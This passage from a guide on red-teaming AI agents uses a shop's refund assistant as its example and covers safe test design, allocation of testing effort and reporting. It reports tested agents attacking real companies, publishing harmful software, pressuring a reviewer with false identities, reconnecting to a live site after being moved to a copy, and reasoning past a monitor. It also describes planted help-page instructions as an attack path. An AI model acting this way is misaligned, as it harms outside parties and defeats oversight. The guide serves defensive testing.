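A successful chat test usually produces harmful text that only the testers read, but tests of tools and shared data can hurt other people. At the shop, a test could pay out real money, expose a customer's phone number or mislead anyone who reads a planted help page before the testers remove it. The tracking company, the second agent's operator and the outside sellers may not have agreed to take part.

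In 2026, AI agents attacked outside companies and people while being tested by some of the field's most experienced organisations. Most of these tests measured hacking ability, so they were very different from tests of a refund assistant, but a shop could make the same ordinary set-up mistakes.

### The tests built by Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in tests that involved an outside company, Irregular. Each test asked the model to find a piece of hidden information on a simulated network. Neither company had noticed that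 the tests had an open internet connection. The prompt said there was no internet access and put no limits on where to look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

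Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company normally checks its invented names but missed this little-known site. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, published in November, Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as companies that disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular. The Record reports that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, attributed its case to a misconfigured test environment, and that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular says that the disclosures after Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue, so the four companies' announcements probably don't represent four independent failures. Irregular disabled the test and, according to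 Semafor, has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) revised that view. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't rely on the model to detect that it has left the exercise.

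The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had criticised Anthropic in a letter because an April incident went undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

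METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October METR has been able to publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but Anthropic's experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on an initial scan.

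### Live internet access at AISI

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July, using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

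AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several cases came close to causing it.

Two of the actions came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That 21% isn't a reliable rate for the model because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts were also misconfigured and led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. These prompts can't fully explain the actions, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

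The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI now requires a justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### An impossible task in October

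A later case involved a test of persistence rather than hacking ability. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, says that the testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent maths problems, supposedly from a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The company repeatedly told the agents never to give up, and about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential information.

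The researchers moved the test to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and reconnected to the real one. A copy offers little protection if the agent can still reach the original. During a test that Epoch AI hadn't arranged, agents sent its staff 487 messages in three hours through a channel the staff had set up to study agents. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

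### Rules of engagement

Conventional security testers deal with these risks in rules of engagement, a document that both sides agree on before testing starts. Sinha and colleagues, in a paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that AI red teams should do the same. The rules set red lines to prevent incidental losses and specify who will disclose what and when. Under them, the system owner gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith and works on repairs, while the red team stays within the agreed bounds and reports what it finds.

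The argument rests on long practice in conventional security, and Sinha and colleagues offer no measurement showing that formal rules prevent accidents. The AISI case supports only part of the argument. AISI had a boundary in mind, but the agents' instructions were incomplete and the network didn't enforce the boundary. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a later Anthropic experiment, stating the rules made models less likely to try to cross a boundary, though Anthropic still recommends adding technical limits.

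For the shop, the rules could follow the order of the work:

1. Get written authority from the owner of every system that the test could touch. The shop can authorise an attack on its own assistant, but not on the tracking company's servers. It may also need the model supplier's permission, since Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading suppliers often don't protect good-faith security research.
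2. Replace every tool with a simulation first, like the program that stands in for the second agent.
3. Use separate accounts and invented data. Before each run, check that no invented name or web address has become a real one. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid the problem because nobody can register them on the public internet.
4. Block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. A tester then tries to reach an outside address from the test environment and confirms that the attempt fails.
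5. Set spending limits in the payment system itself. An attack may get the assistant to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Model usage needs a limit too, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill.
6. Assign someone to supervise each run, with the power to end it.
7. Write down the stop conditions. These should include any contact with a real person or outside company, any payment beyond the test account, and any password or key that the testers didn't plant.
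8. Clean up after every run, including saved notes, planted pages, accounts and pending orders. Otherwise the next run may find them, as AISI's did.
9. Notify anyone affected. The contact details should be ready before testing begins, along with the name of the person who will make the call.

The fourth rule is close to what Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the test environment should normally connect only to the model, and that testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, and have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is a reason to include that search, because the models found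 an unknown flaw in an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may turn out to be false. The shop should give such instructions to any automated attacker it uses. Adding them to the assistant's own prompt would change the system being tested, so the shop has to limit the assistant through the network and the tools instead.

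Supervision has to cover every run because incidents are rare. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would include an incident less than 10% of the time. Supervision also has to check more than the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since built a filter that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. A simpler version that ends a run whenever the assistant tries to contact an address that isn't on the approved list would suit the shop.

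### What a simulation can miss

Suppose the real payment system sometimes takes eight seconds to confirm a refund, but the assistant retries after five, so the customer gets the money twice. A simulated refund tool that answers immediately would not reveal this fault. It could also accept a request that the real system would reject.

Developers disagree about how much a simulation can replace the real internet. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports that OpenAI now favours training its most advanced models without internet access and has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them. Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully. Irregular and AISI both see a case for controlled access to the real internet in tests of hacking ability, since real attackers have that access.

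The case for live access is much weaker at the shop, because its assistant uses a few tools whose normal behaviour the shop can record and copy, including delays and error messages. Testers can also check some of the real software without involving the model. OWASP recommends sending improper requests straight to the layer that controls access to a tool. If the refund function pays $250 when its limit is $200, the testers have found a serious fault.

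### Three stages for the refund tool

The shop can start with simulated payments and use real money only for questions that the earlier stages can't answer.

| Stage | Where a refund request goes | What the testers learn | Most the shop can lose in refunds | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated payments | A program that records it | Whether an attack makes the assistant request an improper refund | Nothing | Confirm that no request can reach the real payment system |
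| 2. Payment company's test system | The real refund function, then a test system that moves no money | Whether the function enforces its limits and handles delays and repeated requests | Nothing | Fix the known faults and get the payment company's written consent |
| 3. Capped test account | The live payment system, using accounts that the shop owns | Whether real payments match the logs | $50 | Delete the test orders and close the account |

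Most of the attempts belong in the first stage. Suppose the testers make 500 attempts and 12 produce a request for an improper refund. In the second stage, they replay each of those 12 several times and find that nine get past the refund function. The owner adds a check that the customer has returned the goods, and the testers replay all 12 again.

For the third stage they choose two of the attacks and a few ordinary refunds, all for $2. A person approves each run and watches the payment record. The money goes from a separate account holding $50 to a card that belongs to the shop. The $50 is a cap only if the account has no overdraft and the payment company can't take a shortfall from the shop's main account. Running all 500 attempts on the live system, with one refund each at the $200 limit, could have cost $100,000.

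The account is too small to test the $200 limit, so the testers check that in the second stage. In the third, they can set the test account's limit to $3 and request $4 to see whether the live system applies the setting at all. The test should stop at the first unexpected payment, even if most of the $50 is left.

The other tools need their own test environments. Until the tracking company gives written consent, the testers can use recorded replies from its service and add hostile notes to them. The testers simulate the second agent, which the scope statement excludes, throughout the engagement.

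## Dividing the testing effort and reporting the result

Simulated tools and capped accounts make tests safer, but setting them up takes days that the shop could have spent on attacks. The shop has to decide how many days each scope gets, and there is no universal rule, even in the newest guidance. OWASP's eight-phase manual gives the order of the work, and the 2026 list of top risks for language-model applications, which OWASP (2026) announced in September, covers what to look for. A team could follow both and still spend anywhere from two to 20 days on the help pages.

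### Three starting positions

Some teams begin with broad single-turn coverage because each test takes little effort to prepare and run. A disguise that works in one message may also help later with a longer attack. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* describes the order in OWASP's 2025 guide, from the model outwards to the running system, as a way to find risks efficiently and use resources well. The Japan AI Safety Institute also leaves attacks on the whole system until last. But even if each test takes little effort, finding a serious flaw may take a lot. For example, testers could find 30 ways to get a fake review and never try the refund function.

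Others start with the whole system, because that is where customers lose money, parcels or private data. The competition results support this approach, since indirect attacks on agents succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The drawback is preparation time. If the staging copy takes a week to build, the team may have nothing to report until the second week.

A team that knows very little about the system can give each scope an equal minimum, so that a bad guess can't leave one untested. This is sensible for the first few days but hard to defend for the whole engagement, partly because "equal" depends on how the team counts. With three scopes, each gets a third of the effort. If the team counts the knowledge base, memory, tools and other agents as separate scopes, ecosystem-level tests get four of the six shares.

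A team could follow both of the first two positions, because one is mainly about where to begin and the other about where to spend most of the time. When OWASP (2025) announced its guide, it called the method "risk-based", which also allows a team to spend more time on a later step than on an earlier one.

### Does practice concentrate too much on models?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the strongest case for shifting effort away from the model. Red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in a finished model. Many failures start elsewhere, such as in the decision to use AI, in the data, or in how components and people interact. The paper concludes that current practice "overindexes on model-specific behaviors".

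It proposes work at two levels. Macro-level red teaming covers seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, while micro-level red teaming covers the model. A third, "meta" level is for coordinating the two and looking for risks that emerge from their interaction. At the inception stage, someone would have asked whether the shop's assistant needs the power to issue refunds. Removing that power would rule out the improper refund, which no amount of attack testing can do.

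The best reply is that a weakness in a model carries over to every product built on it. A developer with thousands of business customers may therefore prevent more harm with a day of model testing than any one of those customers could by testing its own system for a day. The paper describes the two levels of testing as complementary. It also notes that they are difficult to coordinate, that the tools for tracking weaknesses across components still need development, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies by chance. It doesn't measure how much harm a day of either kind of testing prevents.

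The criticism is more convincing for companies that deploy models than for those that develop them. The shop can't retrain its model, and its supplier has already run thousands of single-turn tests, but nobody else will test the shop's help pages. How much the shop can rely on the supplier's testing depends on what the supplier publishes. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) says that testing an application is particularly important when the model's developer doesn't share its full results.

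### A method for splitting the days

The shop could divide its time in three steps:

1. Give every relevant scope a minimum, such as two days.
2. Use those days as a pilot, to learn how long the tests take and what they find.
3. Give each remaining day to the scope where it should prevent the most harm.

A scope is relevant if the threat model includes an attack path within it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) suggests sending at most one light probe for a capability that the system appears to lack, then moving on. For example, testers don't need to spend two days on poisoned-document attacks against an assistant that has no document search.

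The third step needs an estimate of what another day is worth. If a scope contains a serious flaw and testers find it at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that they still haven't found it after *t* days is e⁻ʳᵗ. The expected benefit of testing is therefore:

> benefit = V(1 − e⁻ʳᵗ)

Here *V* is the chance that the scope contains a serious flaw, multiplied by the harm the flaw would do if nobody fixed it. A rate of 0.1 means that finding the flaw takes ten days on average. The formula assumes that the owner repairs whatever the testers find.

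The shop has 40 days for testing. All the inputs below are invented, and the harm is in units of $10,000.

| Scope | Chance of a serious flaw | Harm | V | r | Best number of days | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 40% | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 20 | 6 | 0.2 | 10 | 5.19 |
| Ecosystem-level | 50% | 40 | 20 | 0.1 | 25 | 18.36 |

The total is 27.2 out of a possible 30, or about $272,000 of expected harm prevented. An equal split of 13⅓ days each would give 24.3. It would put more than eight extra days into single-turn tests, which achieve most of their benefit in the first five days. Using all 40 days for ecosystem-level tests would give only 19.6, even though most of the harm is at that level.

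To find the best split, the team looks at the benefit of a little more time in each scope:

> benefit of more time, per day = rVe⁻ʳᵗ

If this were higher in one scope than in another, moving an hour to the higher one would increase the total. At the best split, it is therefore the same everywhere. Calling that common value λ gives:

> t = ln(rV/λ) / r

The team then adjusts λ until the three answers add up to 40, which happens at about 0.164. A spreadsheet can do this in a few seconds.

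At the start, single-turn and ecosystem-level tests are equally valuable, with an *rV* of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for multi-turn tests. Five days of single-turn testing would reduce its *rV* to 0.16, while five days of ecosystem-level testing would reduce its *rV* only to 1.21. This example therefore supports both starting with single-turn tests and spending most of the time on the system.

### How much the guesses matter

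The shop can't know these inputs precisely, so it should try other values before committing to a split. Each row below shows the best split after changing one input.

| Change | Single-turn days | Multi-turn days | Ecosystem-level days | Chance of finding an ecosystem-level flaw, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 92% |
| Ecosystem-level V is 5 | 6.6 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 86% |
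| Ecosystem-level r is 0.3 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 99% |
| Ecosystem-level r is 0.03 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 28.2 | 57% |
| Ecosystem-level r is 0.01 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 24.7 | 22% |
| Ecosystem-level tests need three days of set-up | 4.7 | 9.1 | 26.3 | 90% |

In the second row, *V* is three-quarters lower, perhaps because the refund function already checks that the customer has returned the goods. Ecosystem-level tests still get the most time, because a slow search needs many days even when there is less to gain. If the shop kept its original split when *V* was really 5, the expected benefit would drop only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.4.

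As the discovery rate *r* falls, the best allocation to ecosystem-level tests first rises and then falls. When *r* drops from 0.1 to 0.03, these tests deserve more time because the flaw is harder to find. When it drops further to 0.01, each day achieves so little that the best allocation returns to about 25 days, close to the original plan. But the chance of finding a flaw that exists is then 22% instead of 92%, so a report of "25 days, no serious findings" would give the owner much less assurance than it would at the original rate.

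A team can estimate *r* from how long earlier searches took. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats red teaming as a race to the first success within a limited budget. It uses survival analysis, methods for studying the time until an event, to draw discovery curves that show how success accumulates with effort. The shop's formula gives the simplest such curve, in which the chance of discovery is constant.

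Suppose a testing company did ecosystem-level work on five similar shops and found the first serious flaw in each after 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 days. That is five discoveries in 50 days, so *r* is 0.1 per day. In a sixth shop it searched for 20 days and found nothing. If that shop had a serious flaw, the estimate should include those 20 days and fall to 5/70, or about 0.07. If it had none, the 20 days aren't evidence of how quickly testers find flaws, and *r* stays at 0.1. The company doesn't know which is true, so it should try both values.

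The formula also assumes that each scope has at most one serious flaw, and it ignores what testers learn in one scope and use in another. Its results are too rough to treat as exact, but it can expose disagreements about the plan. If a security engineer wants to spend 30 days on tools and a product manager wants to spend 10, they can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the harm, the chance of a flaw or the speed of the search.

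*V* should include only harm that the owner would act to prevent. An expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to fix weaknesses that testers exposed after very long conversations, for example more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave that way. A dishonest customer trying to get $180 might keep going that long. The shop should decide before testing whether it would repair such a flaw. If it wouldn't, the testing days are better spent elsewhere.

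### What the days cost

Ofcom offers one of the few detailed estimates of a red-team exercise, although its case is fictional. A social media service used mainly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. The service tests it for eating disorder content, using 10,000 prompts that people and a language model have written. The exercise takes 12 people and 143 person-days:

| Work | Person-days |
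|---|---|
| Assembling the team, setting objectives and writing scenarios | 43 |
| Running the tests | 55 |
| Analysing the results and writing the report | 45 |

Running the tests takes only 38% of the time. At that proportion, the shop's 40 days of testing would be part of a 104-day project. If 40 days had to cover everything, only about 15 would remain for tests. Ofcom assumes that this is the service's first exercise and expects later ones to cost less. Its estimate excludes computing and repair costs, and the exercise covers only one type of harm.

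Real examples are less complete, and Ofcom found that no company publishes the full costs of its red teaming. Ofcom reports that OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, which would total $50,000 to $200,000 in fees. Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers. Both exercises date from 2023 or earlier, before today's automated attackers.

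Automation could change how teams divide their testing effort. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that chooses attacks, writes the code to run them and sorts the results. In a test of Llama Scout, a chat model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals, the agent ran 674 attacks (7,727 trials) in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. According to the paper, this reduces weeks of work to hours.

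All three authors work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform required to use the agent. They didn't time a human team on the same task, so "weeks" is their estimate of how long conventional work takes. They acknowledge that the case study was quick because it covered few attack types and harms. In their internal experience, a full assessment takes days.

The 85% attack success rate in the paper's abstract warrants even more caution. It is the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. But the paper's breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so 59.5% of the attacks fully succeeded. Excluding the 152 low-severity findings leaves 421, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The 85% therefore appears to include 152 refusals as successes. The same model also wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

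Running thousands of trials in three hours is still useful if people check the results. Automation would have a smaller effect on the whole project, because in Ofcom's example 88 of the 143 person-days would remain even if running the tests took no time. Dheekonda and colleagues also automate some of the analysis and reporting, which could save more time, but the shop would still have to define an improper refund and check the payment records.

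The case study tested only a chat model. If automation doubled the discovery rate for the shop's single-turn and multi-turn tests but did nothing for planted pages and payment tests, the best split would become about 3.6 days for single-turn tests, 7.7 for multi-turn tests and 28.8 for planted pages and payment tests. The team would do better to spend the time saved on this slower work than on more chat tests.

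### Moving days after the pilot

The pilot gives each scope two days, which leaves 34. Even a pilot with no findings tells the team something, since a flaw that testers usually find quickly is less likely to exist if they have looked and found nothing. If *p* was the original chance of a flaw, the new chance after *t* days without one is:

> new chance = pe⁻ʳᵗ / (1 − p + pe⁻ʳᵗ)

| Scope | Chance of a flaw before the pilot | Chance after two days without a finding | Benefit of the first day | Benefit of the next day |
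|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 40% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 22% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem-level | 50% | 45% | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Two days without a finding halve the chance of a single-turn flaw but hardly change the chance of an ecosystem-level one. The best split of the remaining 34 days is 3.3 for single-turn, 7.9 for multi-turn and 22.8 for ecosystem-level testing, which is very close to the original plan. A short pilot that finds nothing is therefore a poor reason to abandon ecosystem-level testing.

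Practical discoveries should lead the team to reallocate more days. The team may learn that resetting the staging copy takes half a day after each payment test, which lowers *r*, or that a $200 refund can be repeated without limit, which raises *V*. If it finds a flaw, the benefit of finding that flaw is already secured, so the team should ask how likely another one is. If the team found the flaw within an hour during the pilot, in a part of the system that nobody had checked before, the chance of more is probably high, but trying another 20 wordings of the same attack would add very little.

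*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives some evidence for relying on results from the current target as well as old ones. The researchers had to decide which of 30 published jailbreak attacks to try first. Old results were clearly valuable while conditions stayed similar. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, attacks ordered by past success succeeded on 77% of the harmful requests within five attempts, compared with 19% for a random order.

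The researchers then added LlamaGuard, a filter model, and trying the attacks in the same order broke only 19%. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the best. When the order also reflected each attack's description and results from earlier requests against the filter, the rate rose to 34.6%. Most of the drop was therefore probably real protection from the filter, but some came from an outdated ranking.

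That study covered only jailbreaks of chat models, and choosing between attacks isn't quite the same as choosing between scopes. Results from methods that learn as they go can also depend on the order of the requests, which changed one adaptive method's final success rate by up to eight percentage points. The shop should therefore move days between scopes in small steps, perhaps once a week, and keep the minimum for every scope, so that a lucky result in one afternoon doesn't decide the whole plan.

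### When to stop

A team can stop testing a scope when another day would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. At the end of the 40-day plan, an extra day in any scope is worth about 0.16 units, or $1,600. If a day of testing costs $1,000, the shop could justify about 48 days in total. If a day costs $3,000, the shop should stop sooner or question its estimates.

Some findings are serious enough to stop a test early. If the assistant gives one customer another customer's address, the owner should repair that before the team measures how often it happens. *Securing the AI Agent* has a narrower stopping rule for each line of attack. The tester begins with mild requests, uses more aggressive ones only after a refusal, and stops once the evidence confirms a finding. This saves effort, but it finds only the mildest request that works. After the repair, the team has to try the more aggressive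 requests it skipped, because one of them may still work.

A fall in new findings is harder to interpret, because the system may have few flaws left or the method may be exhausted. In the LlamaGuard experiment, a team that kept to the old order would have seen most of its attacks fail and might have attributed all of those failures to the filter. CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate on an unchanged model from 11% to 81%. Red-teamers also tire, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said they often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content.

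Before stopping, the team should spend a day on a different approach, such as having someone who hasn't seen the earlier attempts take over, or switching from planted instructions to planted false facts. If the new approach quickly finds a new flaw, the earlier lack of findings was due more to the method than to the assistant's robustness.

Two testers working separately can also give a rough estimate of what remains. If one finds eight different flaws, the other finds six, and four are the same, the usual estimate of the total is:

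> 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two testers have found ten flaws between them, so about two may be left. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. The method tends to underestimate the number of flaws, because both testers are likely to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. The estimate also covers only the part of the system that both testers searched.

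### Results by scope

The report should give the results for each scope separately, with enough detail for another team to repeat the tests. Here is a shortened, partly invented version for the shop:

| Item | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Ecosystem-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | One message in a new chat | One conversation of up to eight messages | One run, starting from a clean staging copy |
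| Attempts | 360, from 36 requests sent ten times each | 60 | 150, across five paths |
| Successes | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Separate causes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge | Language model, with people checking 88 replies | Language model reading whole transcripts, with people checking 20 | Payment records, stored notes and search logs |
| Days used | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Not tested | Languages other than English | Conversations longer than eight messages | The second agent's response to requests |

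The first row matters because "attempt" has no standard meaning. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-turn conversations rather than the attacker of the same name, lists the budgets of several published attacks. X-Teaming and Crescendo both make three attempts at each harmful behaviour, but X-Teaming allows up to seven turns per attempt and Crescendo up to ten. ICON makes six attempts in sequence. "Three attempts" could therefore mean up to 21 messages or up to 30, so the report should give both the maximum number of messages and the number actually sent.

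The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. The 401 full jailbreaks of Llama Scout were 59.5% of attacks but only about 5% of trials. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which denominator the testers used. The report should also list any harmless requests the assistant refused and any ordinary tasks it failed to complete.

Testers need to group repeated findings by cause. As a practical rule, two findings belong together if one repair stops both. Twelve improper refunds might come from three causes: the assistant treats text on help pages as instructions, the refund function doesn't check for returned goods, and a retry after a delay pays twice. The owner then needs to make three repairs, and the count of 12 mostly reflects how often the testers repeated themselves. In APort Vault, for example, one session produced almost half of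 the improper transfers. If some findings still occur after the repairs, the testers may have to revise the groups.

For each cause, the report should give an example, the harm it could do, the access an attacker would need and the number of attempts the attack took. The examples need protection because anyone who obtains the report could use the working attacks before the shop makes the repairs.

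The report should list the untested paths and the remaining risks from the scope statement next to the results, where the owner will see them. It should also list any other path the team dropped during the engagement. If a path had only a few attempts and no successes, the report should give the upper bound on the failure rate.

### Why one pooled success rate misleads

An owner may ask for a single number to compare with last year's. In this invented example, the shop makes 1,000 attempts in each of two engagements:

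| Scope | First engagement | Second engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 18 of 900 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Multi-turn | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Ecosystem-level | 6 of 20 (30%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All attempts | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 103 of 1,000 (10.3%) |

The success rate fell in every scope, but the pooled rate more than tripled because the second team used a larger share of its attempts on the attacks that usually work. An owner who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the assistant had become much less safe and might even undo the repairs that had improved it. A team can also lower its pooled rate by sending a few thousand more single messages that rarely work.

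In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) explain that a success rate estimates an underlying chance, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets the assistant to do a certain kind of harm. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying chances are comparable and the tests measure them well. They give the medical analogy of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. A larger sample wouldn't make that comparison valid, because the two figures measure different things.

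The pooled rate fails the first condition. It estimates the chance of success for the mixture of attacks the team happened to send, and no real attacker chooses attacks in those proportions. It also counts a conversation and a single message as the same unit. Weighting the scopes by expected harm would be better, but the result would depend on the guesses behind *V*, so the report would have to state those guesses too.

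Averages can also hide changes within one scope. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model at different temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt stayed fairly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success probabilities across prompts changed a great deal. The results for each request therefore belong in an appendix.

If the owner insists on a short summary, three sentences would be more useful than a single percentage, for example: "Sellers can trigger refunds through help pages. Customers can get promises of money in about one conversation in ten. Nobody has tested whether the second agent would change another customer's order."

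### What should trigger a retest

The report describes one version of the assistant, and some of it will be out of date after the next change. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major development, and both before and after a company adds safety measures. The shop can limit the work by deciding in advance which changes affect which tests.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | All three scopes, with new attacks as well as old ones |
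| New system prompt | Single-turn and multi-turn tests, and a sample of the tool tests |
| New or looser filter | Attacks that the old filter blocked, and harmless requests |
| More people can edit the help pages | Planted facts and instructions from the new accounts |
| Higher refund limit | Improper refunds, in one turn and in several |
| New tool, or a new tool description | Every path through that tool |
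| Test copy of the second agent becomes available | The order-change path that the first engagement excluded |

A change to the refund limit is easy to overlook because the assistant's behaviour may stay the same. If the limit rises from $200 to $500, the same attack with the same success rate can cost two and a half times as much. This raises *V*, so the shop should also reconsider how it divides its testing days.

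Repairs need a retest too. Under OWASP's manual, according to NeuralTrust, each successful attack becomes an automatic regression test and is paired with a way to detect the attack in use. The testers should add variations, since a developer can block the exact wording in the report without removing the cause. Ofcom cites a 2023 retest of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, but five months later the two chatbots were still producing false narratives to the same degree.
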